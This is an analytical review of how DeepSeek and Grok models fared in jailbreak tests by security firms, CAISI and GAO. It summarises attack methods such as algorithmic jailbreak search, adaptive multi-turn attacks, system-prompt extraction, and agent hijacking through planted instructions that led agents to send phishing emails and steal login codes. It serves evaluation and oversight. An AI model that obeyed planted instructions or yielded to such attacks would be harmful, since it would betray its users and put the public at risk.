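In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, DeepSeek says it filters hate speech, pornography and violence out of its raw training data and later trains its models on special safety data to strengthen their "inherent safety capabilities". It also lists an internal risk management system, safety assessments and red-teaming among its safety measures. It published an evaluation of R1 in *Nature*, making it the first major AI company to submit the risks of its models to peer review, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals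 AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025).

In these general statements about itself, DeepSeek does not list requests that its models should refuse, set a target rate or promise to withhold a model that does badly. Its statement about training data is a little more specific. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models credits DeepSeek for saying what it does to the data and why, but not for explaining how. An outsider therefore cannot check whether the filters removed, for example, instructions for making explosives.

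DeepSeek also writes that "the technology itself is neutral" and that risks arise from how people apply it. This matches its terms, which pass responsibility to users and programmers, and its licences, which impose almost no requirements. DeepSeek takes a position in these documents on who should prevent misuse, but it does not say that its models should answer harmful requests, and its safety training would make little sense if that were its position.

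### What a tester can hold DeepSeek to

Suppose a tester gets usable instructions for a fraud from R1 running on her own computer. This breaks neither the licence nor any refusal rule that DeepSeek published for the model. The answer is only weak evidence against the claim of inherent safety, because no developer's safety training stops everything. A high compliance rate over many such requests would be much stronger evidence.

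If she gets the same answer from the app, she has probably broken the user terms. Whether DeepSeek has breached a legal duty depends on whether the service was for the public in mainland China and whether Chinese law forbids the content. One answer could not show that the service falls below the standard, which allows 15 wrong answers in 300. To test that, she would need a suitable set of questions, and the standard does not require providers to publish theirs. She could not use a poor HarmBench score instead, because HarmBench covers different subjects.

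It is also hard to infer DeepSeek's own priorities from its legal duties. Every provider of a public chatbot in mainland China must block content that incites subversion, so a political refusal there mainly shows that the company follows the law. Audits of political answers from the downloaded models are better evidence of its priorities, because the filter is absent and the Measures probably do not apply to a private user. Even those results are ambiguous, since DeepSeek may train one model to satisfy Chinese regulators and then publish the same weights for everyone.

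## Attack tests by security firms and universities

The early reports about R1 and Grok 3 came mostly from jailbreak tests. Security firms published the best-known tests between January and July 2025, one of them with a university. These results are now out of date because Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4.1 have replaced the models the firms tested, and the American models in the comparisons are just as old.

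### The Cisco and University of Pennsylvania test

Cisco published its report on R1 on 31 January 2025, according to *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025). The team came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. Their algorithm found a jailbreak for each of the 50 requests they drew from HarmBench's 400, and the assessment cost less than $50.

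The team ran the models at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. A low temperature only makes answers more predictable, so R1 was not in an especially cautious mode when it failed. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* incorrectly describes temperature 0 as the setting at which models follow their guardrails most strictly.

Cisco also tested five American models and showed their results in a chart. ITPro's report on the chart gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26%, the same as o1-preview. This is probably a misprint for 36%, the figure in Capacity's report. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* also gives a range of 36% to 96% for the models other than R1 and o1. In ITPro's own breakdown, Claude complied with 87.5% of the cybercrime requests and an average of about 26% in the other categories, so its overall rate should be above 26%.

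In the table below, the counts and intervals follow from the reported rates.

| Model | Successful attacks, out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% | 49% to 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
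| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

### What 50 requests can show

The intervals allow for luck in the choice of requests. If the algorithm would succeed on a share *p* of all similar requests, its chance of succeeding on 50 out of 50 is *p*^50. When *p* is 0.93, this chance is between 2% and 3%, which is about the cutoff for the usual 95% interval. A model that resists 7% of such requests could therefore have failed on all 50, as R1 did. The same method gives Llama a range of about 86% to 99.5%, which includes almost all of R1's range.

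Assuming that every model faced the same 50 requests, R1 and Llama differed only on the two that Llama resisted. If the two models were equally weak, both of those requests would favor the same model half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time, so the test doesn't show that R1 was weaker than Llama. GPT-4o resisted seven requests that R1 did not. Seven coin tosses all match only once in 64 tries, so R1 was probably weaker than GPT-4o. It was certainly weaker than o1-preview against this algorithm.

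A larger sample might not have separated R1 from Llama either, because an attack that nearly always succeeds can show very little difference between weak models.

Cisco's 100% attack success rate for R1 does not measure how serious the answers were. Cisco counted an attack as successful whenever R1 gave an "affirmative answer", and it does not report whether the answers were correct. Some of the 50 successful attacks may have been requests for song lyrics, which HarmBench includes.

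Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised" R1's safety. ITPro points out that no direct evidence supports this. The chart gives some evidence against Cisco's suggestion, because o1-preview, also a reasoning model, resisted attacks best, while Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, did about as badly as R1. A comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, would have been more informative, but the chart did not include V3.

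### Enkrypt AI's test of R1

Enkrypt AI (2025), a Boston company, announced a test of R1 on the same day as Cisco. According to its *Red Teaming Report* (2025), 45% of attempts to obtain hate speech, self-harm, sexual or criminal content succeeded. The testers wrapped each harmful goal in a story or used a standard format that adjusted to the model's replies. The 45% is therefore an attack success rate, and it is unknown how often R1 would answer the same requests if asked directly.

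In its test of chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, Enkrypt AI put "malicious queries" to the model, and 13% succeeded. The firm does not mention any wrapping of these queries and gives no sample size for either test.

The press mostly repeated the claim that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output. R1's rate was 45%, so o1's must have been about 4%. Enkrypt AI's other ratios imply rates of about 7.5% for Claude 3 Opus and 18% for GPT-4o. Ratios with such small denominators are unstable. If Enkrypt AI ran 100 tests, o1 failed about four, and one failure more or fewer would have changed "11 times" to 9 or 15. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the attack. GPT-4o's rate was about 18% here and 86% in Cisco's test.

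Some of the successful attacks produced answers that look mild. Enkrypt AI prints an answer about terrorist recruitment framed as advice on countering it, though Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* describes the same answer as a "persuasive" recruitment blog. Enkrypt AI's printed example of insecure code is an ordinary programming technique from the DOS era. If many of its coding requests were like this one, the 78% success rate it reports for malicious code is too high.

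### Grok 3 and Grok 4 under attack

Adversa AI's *Grok 3 Jailbreak and AI Red Teaming* appeared on 18 February 2025, the day after xAI launched the model. The firm tried three families of attack, which exploit wording and persuasion, the model's grasp of programming, and the way it processes fragments of text. Adversa AI says that every approach worked and that the model failed on every risk tested, including explosives and illegal drugs. The first attack, which was already known, worked before the firm had tried to invent a new one.

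Adversa AI does not say how many attempts it made, so its success rate cannot be calculated. If it tried one attack from each family, three successes in three attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The firm warns that its assessment is "not an exhaustive ranking". The result is good evidence that Grok 3 could be jailbroken easily in its first days, but it does not show how often attacks would succeed or whether Grok 3 was worse than other models.

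Adversa AI also tried to extract Grok 3's system prompt. The model did not reveal it when asked openly but did under attack.

Holistic AI published its *Grok-3 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* (2025) a week later. The firm tested the model with 37 jailbreak prompts, drawn from its own collection and published research, and got 36 unsafe answers. The same prompts produced 25 unsafe answers from R1 and none from o1. The gap between Grok 3 and R1 is too wide to plausibly be chance. But the prompts that the firm names are closely related, so the set is weaker evidence than 37 independent attacks would be. Holistic AI called the audit preliminary.

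In July 2025, after Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages, Holistic AI tested Grok 4. The firm's *Proactive AI Governance Could’ve Helped the Grok 4 Launch* describes three sets of 100 prompts each, though SiliconANGLE's *Holistic AI report* (2025) puts the total at 100. Grok 4 gave unsafe answers to 90% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 97% for Grok 3. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance, and Holistic AI does not say whether both models got the same prompts.

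Holistic AI tested Grok 4 through xAI's programming interface because developers would build on the model that way. Developers normally add instructions called a system prompt, however, and the firm does not say whether it used one. SplxAI, another security company, found that a system prompt greatly changed the results. Without one, Grok 4 scored 0.3 out of 100 for security and 0.4 for safety, against 34 and 18 for GPT-4o. With a basic system prompt, Grok 4's scores rose to 91 and 99. The test used more than 1,000 attack scenarios, according to CyberScoop. xAI's own app has a system prompt, so the low scores do not apply to Grok as people use it there.

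The four firms used different methods to access the model and judge its answers. All four sell products related to AI safety or security.

| Test | Access route | Who judged the answers | What the firm sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, R1 | Not stated | Software, then people | AI Defense, a security product |
| Enkrypt AI, R1 | Not stated | Not stated | A platform for detecting and removing threats |
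| Adversa AI, Grok 3 | Not stated | Not stated | A red-teaming platform |
| Holistic AI, Grok 3 | "Think" (reasoning) mode, without the programming interface | A language model, then people | An AI governance platform |
| Holistic AI, Grok 4 | xAI's programming interface | People | The same platform |

Adversa AI probably used xAI's chat product, since Holistic AI found that Grok 3 still had no programming interface a week later. DeepSeek's filter blocked most jailbreak prompts in DeepSeek's own test, so Cisco's 100% success rate against R1 suggests that Cisco either tested the model without the filter or used an attack that got past it.

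None of the firms reports having checked whether the answers were accurate. Holistic AI's reviewers confirmed that the language model had correctly sorted Grok 3's answers into safe and unsafe, but not that the answers were accurate. Adversa AI was impressed by how detailed Grok 3's answers were, but a detailed answer can still be wrong. If the instructions in an answer don't work, a success rate that counts it overstates the danger.

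### Resistance to attack and willingness to answer

These tests measure how well a model resists attack, not how readily it answers a plain harmful request. Holistic AI's audit of Grok 4 shows the difference best because it covers both. In that audit, 90% of the jailbreak prompts succeeded, but the model gave unsafe answers to only 15% of overtly malicious requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence, and to 11% of a milder set of harmful requests. The results for plain requests are not good, but the 90% figure alone would give a badly mistaken idea of how Grok 4 usually behaved.

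The firm's results for R1 show a similar pattern. Holistic AI reports that R1 gave 27 unsafe answers to 237 prompts. If the 237 include the 37 jailbreak prompts, which account for 25 of those answers, R1 gave only two unsafe answers to the other 200. On the same assumption, o1 gave five, so R1 was no worse than o1 on these prompts, although it was far worse under attack. The assumption is reasonable because Holistic AI's *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library* lists GPT-4.5 with one unsafe answer in 237 and one failure in 37. However, the Grok 3 audit does not describe the other 200 prompts, and they may have been easier than DeepSeek's own plain questions. About a quarter of DeepSeek's questions drew unsafe answers.

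Attack success rates also vary widely for a single model. Enkrypt AI reported the lowest rate for R1, at 45%. Holistic AI's fixed list of known prompts worked 68% of the time, and DeepSeek's own jailbreak templates worked 86% of the time. HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws* reports 91% from AppSOC, another security firm. Cisco's algorithm reached 100%, and the US standards centre later reported 94% for the R1-0528 revision. These figures do not contradict each other, because success rates depend on the attack as well as the model, and an algorithm that keeps searching should do better than a fixed list.

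Some jailbreaks state the harmful request openly and pressure the model to answer it, while others hide the request's purpose, so a rule based on clear intent may not cover it. None of the firms separated these two kinds of success, so their rates don't measure how often a model broke its developer's rule.

Attack tests are relevant to safety because a person who badly wants dangerous help will not stop at the first refusal. Known jailbreak prompts are free, and Cisco's search cost less than $50. But a poor result is weak evidence about what the developer wanted, because a developer can want its model to refuse and still fail to make the refusals robust.

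### Whether R1 was singled out

Commenters on Cisco's post objected that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better than R1 in Cisco's own chart. One thought the only real difference was R1's country of origin. The trade publication CX Today similarly wrote that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama and GPT-4o, though it had done far worse than other rivals.

Cisco overstated the difference between DeepSeek's R1 and Llama. It wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with those of other leading models, which showed at least partial resistance, but Llama resisted only two of 50 requests. A fairer headline would have been that two models with open weights, one Chinese and one American, failed almost completely.

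Sampling error can't explain the gap between R1 and the models at the other end of the chart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted 32 of the 50 requests and o1-preview resisted 37. SecurityWeek reported that several firms had also jailbroken R1 with long-known methods that the makers of other models had already addressed. Holistic AI's results fit that account, since all 37 of its prompts failed against o1.

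The stronger models are still not secure in every respect. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), published three days after Cisco's report, called R1's guardrails "illusory and easily removed" and said the same of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. The weakness it examined, that customers can train these models further, is different from the one Cisco tested.

In a later Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight models with open weights, including DeepSeek-V3.1. They sent each model 1,024 single messages and also held longer conversations in which the attacker adapted to the replies. The single messages worked 18% of the time against V3.1, the second-highest rate of the eight. In the conversations the rate rose to 80%, below the rates for Mistral Large-2 (93%), Llama 3.3 (87%) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (86%)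 but above that for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b (40%). By late 2025, DeepSeek was weak against attacks, but not unusually so for a developer of open models.

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the developers' priorities. They note that Meta leaves it to developers who build on Llama to tailor its safety to their own uses, and that DeepSeek does not acknowledge safety or security in its technical report on V3. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred the priorities from documents and did not test it. The comparison covers only eight models of very different sizes, so other causes could produce the same pattern.

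### The firms' commercial interest

Companies that sell protection for AI models benefit when models look unsafe. After reporting its result, Cisco recommended that businesses use third-party guardrails. Enkrypt AI's chief executive, Sahil Agarwal, told Computer Weekly that guardrails and continuous monitoring were essential, and Holistic AI ended its Grok 3 audit by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Chang and colleagues are unusually frank about this, stating that their findings are meant to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions".

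The firms' commercial interest gives them a reason to choose strong attacks, count doubtful answers as failures and publish quickly while a model is in the news. This is a good reason to distrust the absolute rates, especially those from Enkrypt AI and Adversa AI, which nobody can check without sample sizes. It explains the differences between models less well, because a firm that sells guardrails would like every model to fail, including o1. Holistic AI also published a perfect score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet three days after its Grok 3 audit, which would be surprising if it had tuned its test to produce failures.

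The developers have conceded much of what the firms found, which is the best answer to the objection about the firms' interest. DeepSeek had an incentive to make R1 look safe, yet its own jailbreak results for the unfiltered model are in the same range as the firms'. xAI has admitted that earlier versions of Grok would help with serious crime. The firms' interest still matters for Grok 4, because xAI's own jailbreak figures were far lower than Holistic AI's.

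### Attacks on later models

Reports of weak resistance to attacks have continued with newer versions. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested Grok 4.1 Fast for Cisco with its reasoning switched on and with it switched off. In each setting, they sent the model 2,006 single messages and also tested it in longer conversations.

| Grok 4.1 Fast | Attack success, single message | Attack success, conversation |
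|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Reasoning on | 24% | 43% |

The 88% conversation rate was the highest among the 15 models and configurations in the study. Switching on reasoning roughly halved it, which seems inconsistent with Cisco's earlier suggestion that training R1 to reason had damaged its safety. These rates are not comparable with those for DeepSeek-V3.1 because Cisco changed its prompts between the tests.

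In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of another security vendor, ranked Grok 4.3 last among the latest flagship models on its security index, with 16 points compared with 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research group FAR.AI, reports an attack that worked every time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official interface.

Conley and Chang interpret such figures more carefully than the reports of early 2025 did. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product and deliberately included prompts that were hard to resist. They warn that the results do not estimate how often real users receive harmful answers.

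## Tests by United States government bodies

Two American government bodies, neither of which sells security products, have also tested these developers' models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has examined DeepSeek's models since 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Grok and three other American chatbots in spring 2026.

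### CAISI's jailbreak test of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance in subjects such as mathematics and software engineering. The evaluation also covered jailbreaks, attacks on AI agents and answers to political questions.

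*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights, not through the developers' interfaces. This can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because the other three models have no public weights. DeepSeek's models were therefore tested without the hosted service's filter, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 probably kept whatever filters their developers apply.

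R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the newer V3.1 was less secure overall. The evaluation summary does not give the number of requests or identify the graders, but an 86-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance even with 30 requests. The gap is also consistent with DeepSeek's own jailbreak results for the unfiltered R1.

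Ticong gives slightly different figures of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models on requests about phishing, malware and other restricted uses. R1-0528's 94% is just below that range, so Ticong's figures may cover only some of the requests. CAISI's own figure is safer to use.

CAISI's summary does not give the compliance rate for the same requests without a jailbreak, which would be the most useful number for judging adherence. The 94% rate with a jailbreak is a poor guide to it, because the two rates can differ widely, as they did in Holistic AI's audit of Grok 4. The closest figure for DeepSeek is the company's own result for R1 without a jailbreak, which came from different questions and an earlier version of the model.

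### Hijacked agents and political narratives

CAISI also tested whether agents built on DeepSeek's models could be hijacked. An agent is a program in which a model carries out tasks with tools such as email. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent will read. Each test combines a legitimate task, such as one involving a user's documents, with a planted instruction to do something else. CAISI counts the agent as hijacked if it carries out the planted instruction.

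CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to Ticong. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model did so in none.

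These results are only indirectly related to refusal. The user in a hijacking test asks for nothing harmful, so neither xAI's test of clear intent nor DeepSeek's rules for customers would apply to that request. An agent can fail because it mistakes the text it is reading for its user's instructions. But a model that reliably declined to write phishing emails for anyone would resist some of these attacks, so the high rates suggest that DeepSeek's models were also weak at refusing harmful requests.

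CAISI's third result was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Daily Security Review reports that the test used 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. Ticong gives V3.1's rate as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. On those figures, V3.1 echoed the narratives about twice as often as the American models in English and four to six times as often in Chinese.

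CAISI ran the weights itself, so DeepSeek's keyword filter cannot have caused this result. But the score counts the narratives a model repeats, and a model that declined a question would presumably repeat none, so the score measures a different kind of political control from refusal. In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that R1-0528 aligned with about 26% of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, and called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with the earlier ones.

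### The political mandate and the choice of rivals

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and the centre's tasks include assessing "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI. CAISI's announcement opens with a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The centre is the AI industry's main contact in the government and describes its work as part of securing American leadership.

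Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped the evaluation would bring more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes the evaluation as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) drew attention to the phrase "adversary AI", which Lutnick also used.

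The programmer Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation a political "hit piece". He mainly objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot reproduce, and left out open models such as Llama and Mistral. He accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and attributes this, without giving evidence, to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training. Hartford has an interest of his own, since he makes models with their refusals removed.

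Hartford is partly right about the rival models. In Cisco's later test of open models, Mistral Large-2 and Llama 3.3 stopped refusing during long conversations more often than DeepSeek V3.1 did. If CAISI had included models like these, DeepSeek's results would probably have stood out much less.

But CAISI did include one open model, gpt-oss. Hartford dismisses it as "hilariously easy to jailbreak", though the results give some reason to doubt this. If the 8% is an equal average over all four American models, gpt-oss cannot have answered more than 32% of the requests (4 × 8), even if the other three refused everything. On that assumption, at least one open model resisted the jailbreak far better than R1-0528, so open weights alone do not explain DeepSeek's result.

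Hartford also objects that nobody tested the American models for American bias. This is a fair objection to any claim that the American models are less biased in general, but it doesn't affect the finding that DeepSeek's models repeat Beijing's positions more often.

A political mandate can influence which countries' models an agency tests, which rivals it picks and how its press office words the findings, but it is much less likely to turn a small difference into a gap of 94% against 8%. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it found that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's V3.1 for 35% less on average, but by May 2026 it had found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

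### CAISI's later tests

In that evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI ran nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also compared costs, and concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. It did not test refusal and reported no jailbreak or hijacking test.

Two months later, CAISI covered V4's safeguards in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which uses V4 as a comparison for an open model from the Beijing firm Z.ai. This report is much more informative about refusal than the 2025 summary because CAISI tested the models both with and without jailbreaks and described its method.

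CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks also have honest uses. It first sent the requests without a jailbreak, then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the result for the most effective one. Other language models judged whether each answer fully complied. A separate score counted the relevant keywords in each answer, which is useful because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something useless. With GLM-5.2, the most effective jailbreak tended to make the answers less detailed.

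This method gives lower rates than Cisco's for the same weaknesses. Suppose one jailbreak works only on the first 15 of 30 requests and another only on the other 15. Cisco would report 100%, since each request has a jailbreak that works. CAISI would report 50%, the success rate of either jailbreak across all 30.

CAISI tested the models on biology with a private set of sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 answered them much more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models, which included V4. V4 must therefore also have answered far more of them than the American models did. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models appeared both with and without a jailbreak, and the same is probably true of V4. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open models, which include V4.

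Part of the gap comes from filters. CAISI ran V4 from downloaded weights on its own servers without adding safeguards, but tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters for particular subjects. It warns that DeepSeek's own interface might give different results. The comparison is fair for someone deciding which model to run, but less so for judging how well each developer trained its model to refuse. Sensitive questions are also not necessarily malicious. DeepSeek has published no rule telling downloaded copies of V4 to decline such questions, so V4 did not break a published rule by answering them.

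In the same report, GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on stated intent. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing working attacks on software without any malicious framing. A model trained on a rule like xAI's, which requires clear intent, could behave this way and still follow the rule.

| CAISI report | DeepSeek models included | Refusal | Agent hijacking | Political answers |
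|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, on DeepSeek | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| December 2025, on Kimi K2 Thinking | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | No | No | Yes |
| May 2026, on V4 Pro | V4 Pro | No | No | No |
| July 2026, on GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Yes, with and without jailbreaks | Yes | No |

None of the four reports compares these models with Grok. xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI early access to its models, so the centre could in principle run the same refusal tests on Grok that it has run on DeepSeek's models.

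### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

The other government test did include Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to find out how people could misuse commercial AI. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

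GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web-traffic data, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains. It considered only American platforms, so it did not test DeepSeek. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic harm. They used the consumer versions available at the time. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the Grok version as Grok 4, which may refer to any version in that series.

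Every platform refused at first. The investigators got around the refusals with common techniques, and each platform then supplied usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO checked the material through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged the resulting plans largely viable. The plans contained errors, such as inaccurate maps, and GAO did not test every instruction. It assessed whether the information would help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

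This check goes further than those of the security firms, none of which reported testing whether a harmful answer was correct. But the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, MeriTalk reports. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest.

GAO also did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search. It acknowledges that the information was not new but argues that the danger lies in speed, since the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO did not measure that difference, which would have required a second group of investigators working on the same scenarios with only a search engine. Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over searching. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring speed was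 outside the scope of its work, IBTimes UK reports.

The other companies mostly pointed to changes since the spring. Google said the tests had used earlier models, SpaceXAI said it had strengthened Grok's safety measures, and Anthropic described new protections. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said the model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. IBTimes UK notes that GAO's report contains no independent check of this. Replaying old requests is also an easier test than facing a live investigator, who would adapt to the new model's refusals.

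The companies' systems also reacted to some conversations. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or faults.

### Grok's part in the covert test

GAO hid which platform produced each result, so outsiders cannot attribute any particular plan, scenario or response to Grok. The only findings known to apply to Grok are those GAO reported for all four platforms. Grok refused at first, but the investigators got past its safeguards and obtained usable information within 12 hours. The same is true of Claude, so the test gives no evidence that Grok is unusually permissive.

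The results also do not show that the four platforms are equally safe. Each platform had one test, and the scenarios differed. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results do not support comparisons between platforms. Testers might have succeeded against one platform after twenty minutes and another after eleven hours, and both would count as a success within 12 hours.

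It is also hard to say whether Grok broke xAI's rules. A plan for a mass-casualty bombing clearly falls under the heightened safeguards of the framework in force that spring, but Grok may have been given the grid scenario instead, for which the intent rule is more relevant. The exception for readily available information might also apply, because GAO says the information was not new, though xAI could hardly have meant that exception to cover a finished attack plan.

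## Harmful requests made without an attack

Jailbreak tests measure how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. xAI's refusal rules mostly describe a person who openly asks for help with a crime or a weapon, so a plain request is the most direct test of adherence. The basic refusal policy requires clear criminal intent, so it may not cover someone who asks how to make a nerve agent without giving a reason. From August 2025 to June 2026, xAI's stronger safeguards covered that question because they depended on foreseeable risk, but no similar rule covered a question about fraud asked without a reason.

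### Case reports about Grok

In February 2025 Linus Ekenstam, who co-founded a software company, wrote on X that Grok 3 had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons and a list of suppliers. xAI added safeguards after the outcry. VentureBeat quotes Ekenstam as saying that these seemed to be working, but that he could still get around some of them. Daily Dot's *‘Turn it off’* reports that he had also asked Grok to assassinate Musk.

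Neither article prints the request about chemical weapons, so it is unclear whether the request was made without an attack. The OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists four articles on the claim. Judging by their summaries, they mostly retell the same demonstration, and none mentions a check of the chemistry.

xAI's *Draft Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 February, gives requests for step-by-step instructions for mass violence as an example of what should trigger heightened safeguards. That fits Ekenstam's report closely, but the draft did not cover Grok 3, and the user policy's ban on weapons development bound only customers.

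*xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a July 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a tester's two days of trials just after the model's launch. Grok 4 gave instructions for making two nerve agents and fentanyl and for growing plague bacteria, and it wrote terrorist propaganda in Arabic. The summaries of its reasoning often described a request as dangerous or illegal before the model answered it. If those summaries are accurate, Grok 4 could recognise harmful requests but failed to refuse them.

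The tester says that none of this required a jailbreak, which is mostly fair, since the post describes no role play or gradual escalation. But few of the requests were plain by a strict definition. Several came with a weak educational excuse, some also told the model to ignore other instructions, and one about self-harm never mentioned self-harm. A rule based on subject matter should still apply to requests with such weak excuses.

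The post lists successes but not the number of requests Grok 4 refused, so it gives no compliance rate. Within a few days the tester noticed new keyword filters for chemical, biological and self-harm requests, but the filters did not stop any of the methods in the post. The tester then spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff and saw no further change.

xAI had no refusal rule in force for the model at the time, because it did not finish its framework until 20 August. According to Nolan, xAI adviser Dan Hendrycks said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Such tests measure what a model knows and can do, so good results would not have shown that it refused harmful requests. xAI had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, but the commitment Nolan discusses concerns what companies disclose about their models.

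The clearest breach therefore came in late August, when Grok 4 answered a plain request about a chemical weapon in AI Lab Watch's single informal trial. xAI's heightened safeguards already applied by then, and only the exception for readily available information could excuse the answer.

Grok was more cautious by early 2026, when the British radio station LBC investigated it. Henrys reports in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons* that Grok tried to steer reporters towards safer topics. When they asked for details of anthrax production, it said biosecurity regulations restricted such instructions. This is roughly what xAI's framework required.

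The reporters then bypassed the safeguards in less than five minutes and obtained instructions for ricin and mustard gas, among other agents. They could not do the same with other popular chatbots. Because they had to bypass a refusal, the harmful answers are evidence of how well the chatbot resists attacks, not how it responds to plain requests.

Those answers probably still broke xAI's rule. Its December 2025 framework restricted detailed help with producing listed agents, whatever reason the user gave. James Milnes, a former NATO specialist, told LBC that most of the underlying knowledge had been public for years. If so, some of the answers might fall under the exception for readily available information. Another specialist, Lennie Phillips, thought Grok's advice would increase the number of people who might try, and would make them harder to catch.

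### Case reports about DeepSeek-R1

The Wall Street Journal gave DeepSeek's R1 and ChatGPT the same harmful requests in February 2025, and R1 complied with requests that ChatGPT refused. The newspaper described R1 as open to manipulation, so some of the requests probably used an attack. DeepSeek had not published any rule on what R1 should refuse, so R1's compliance did not break a written rule.

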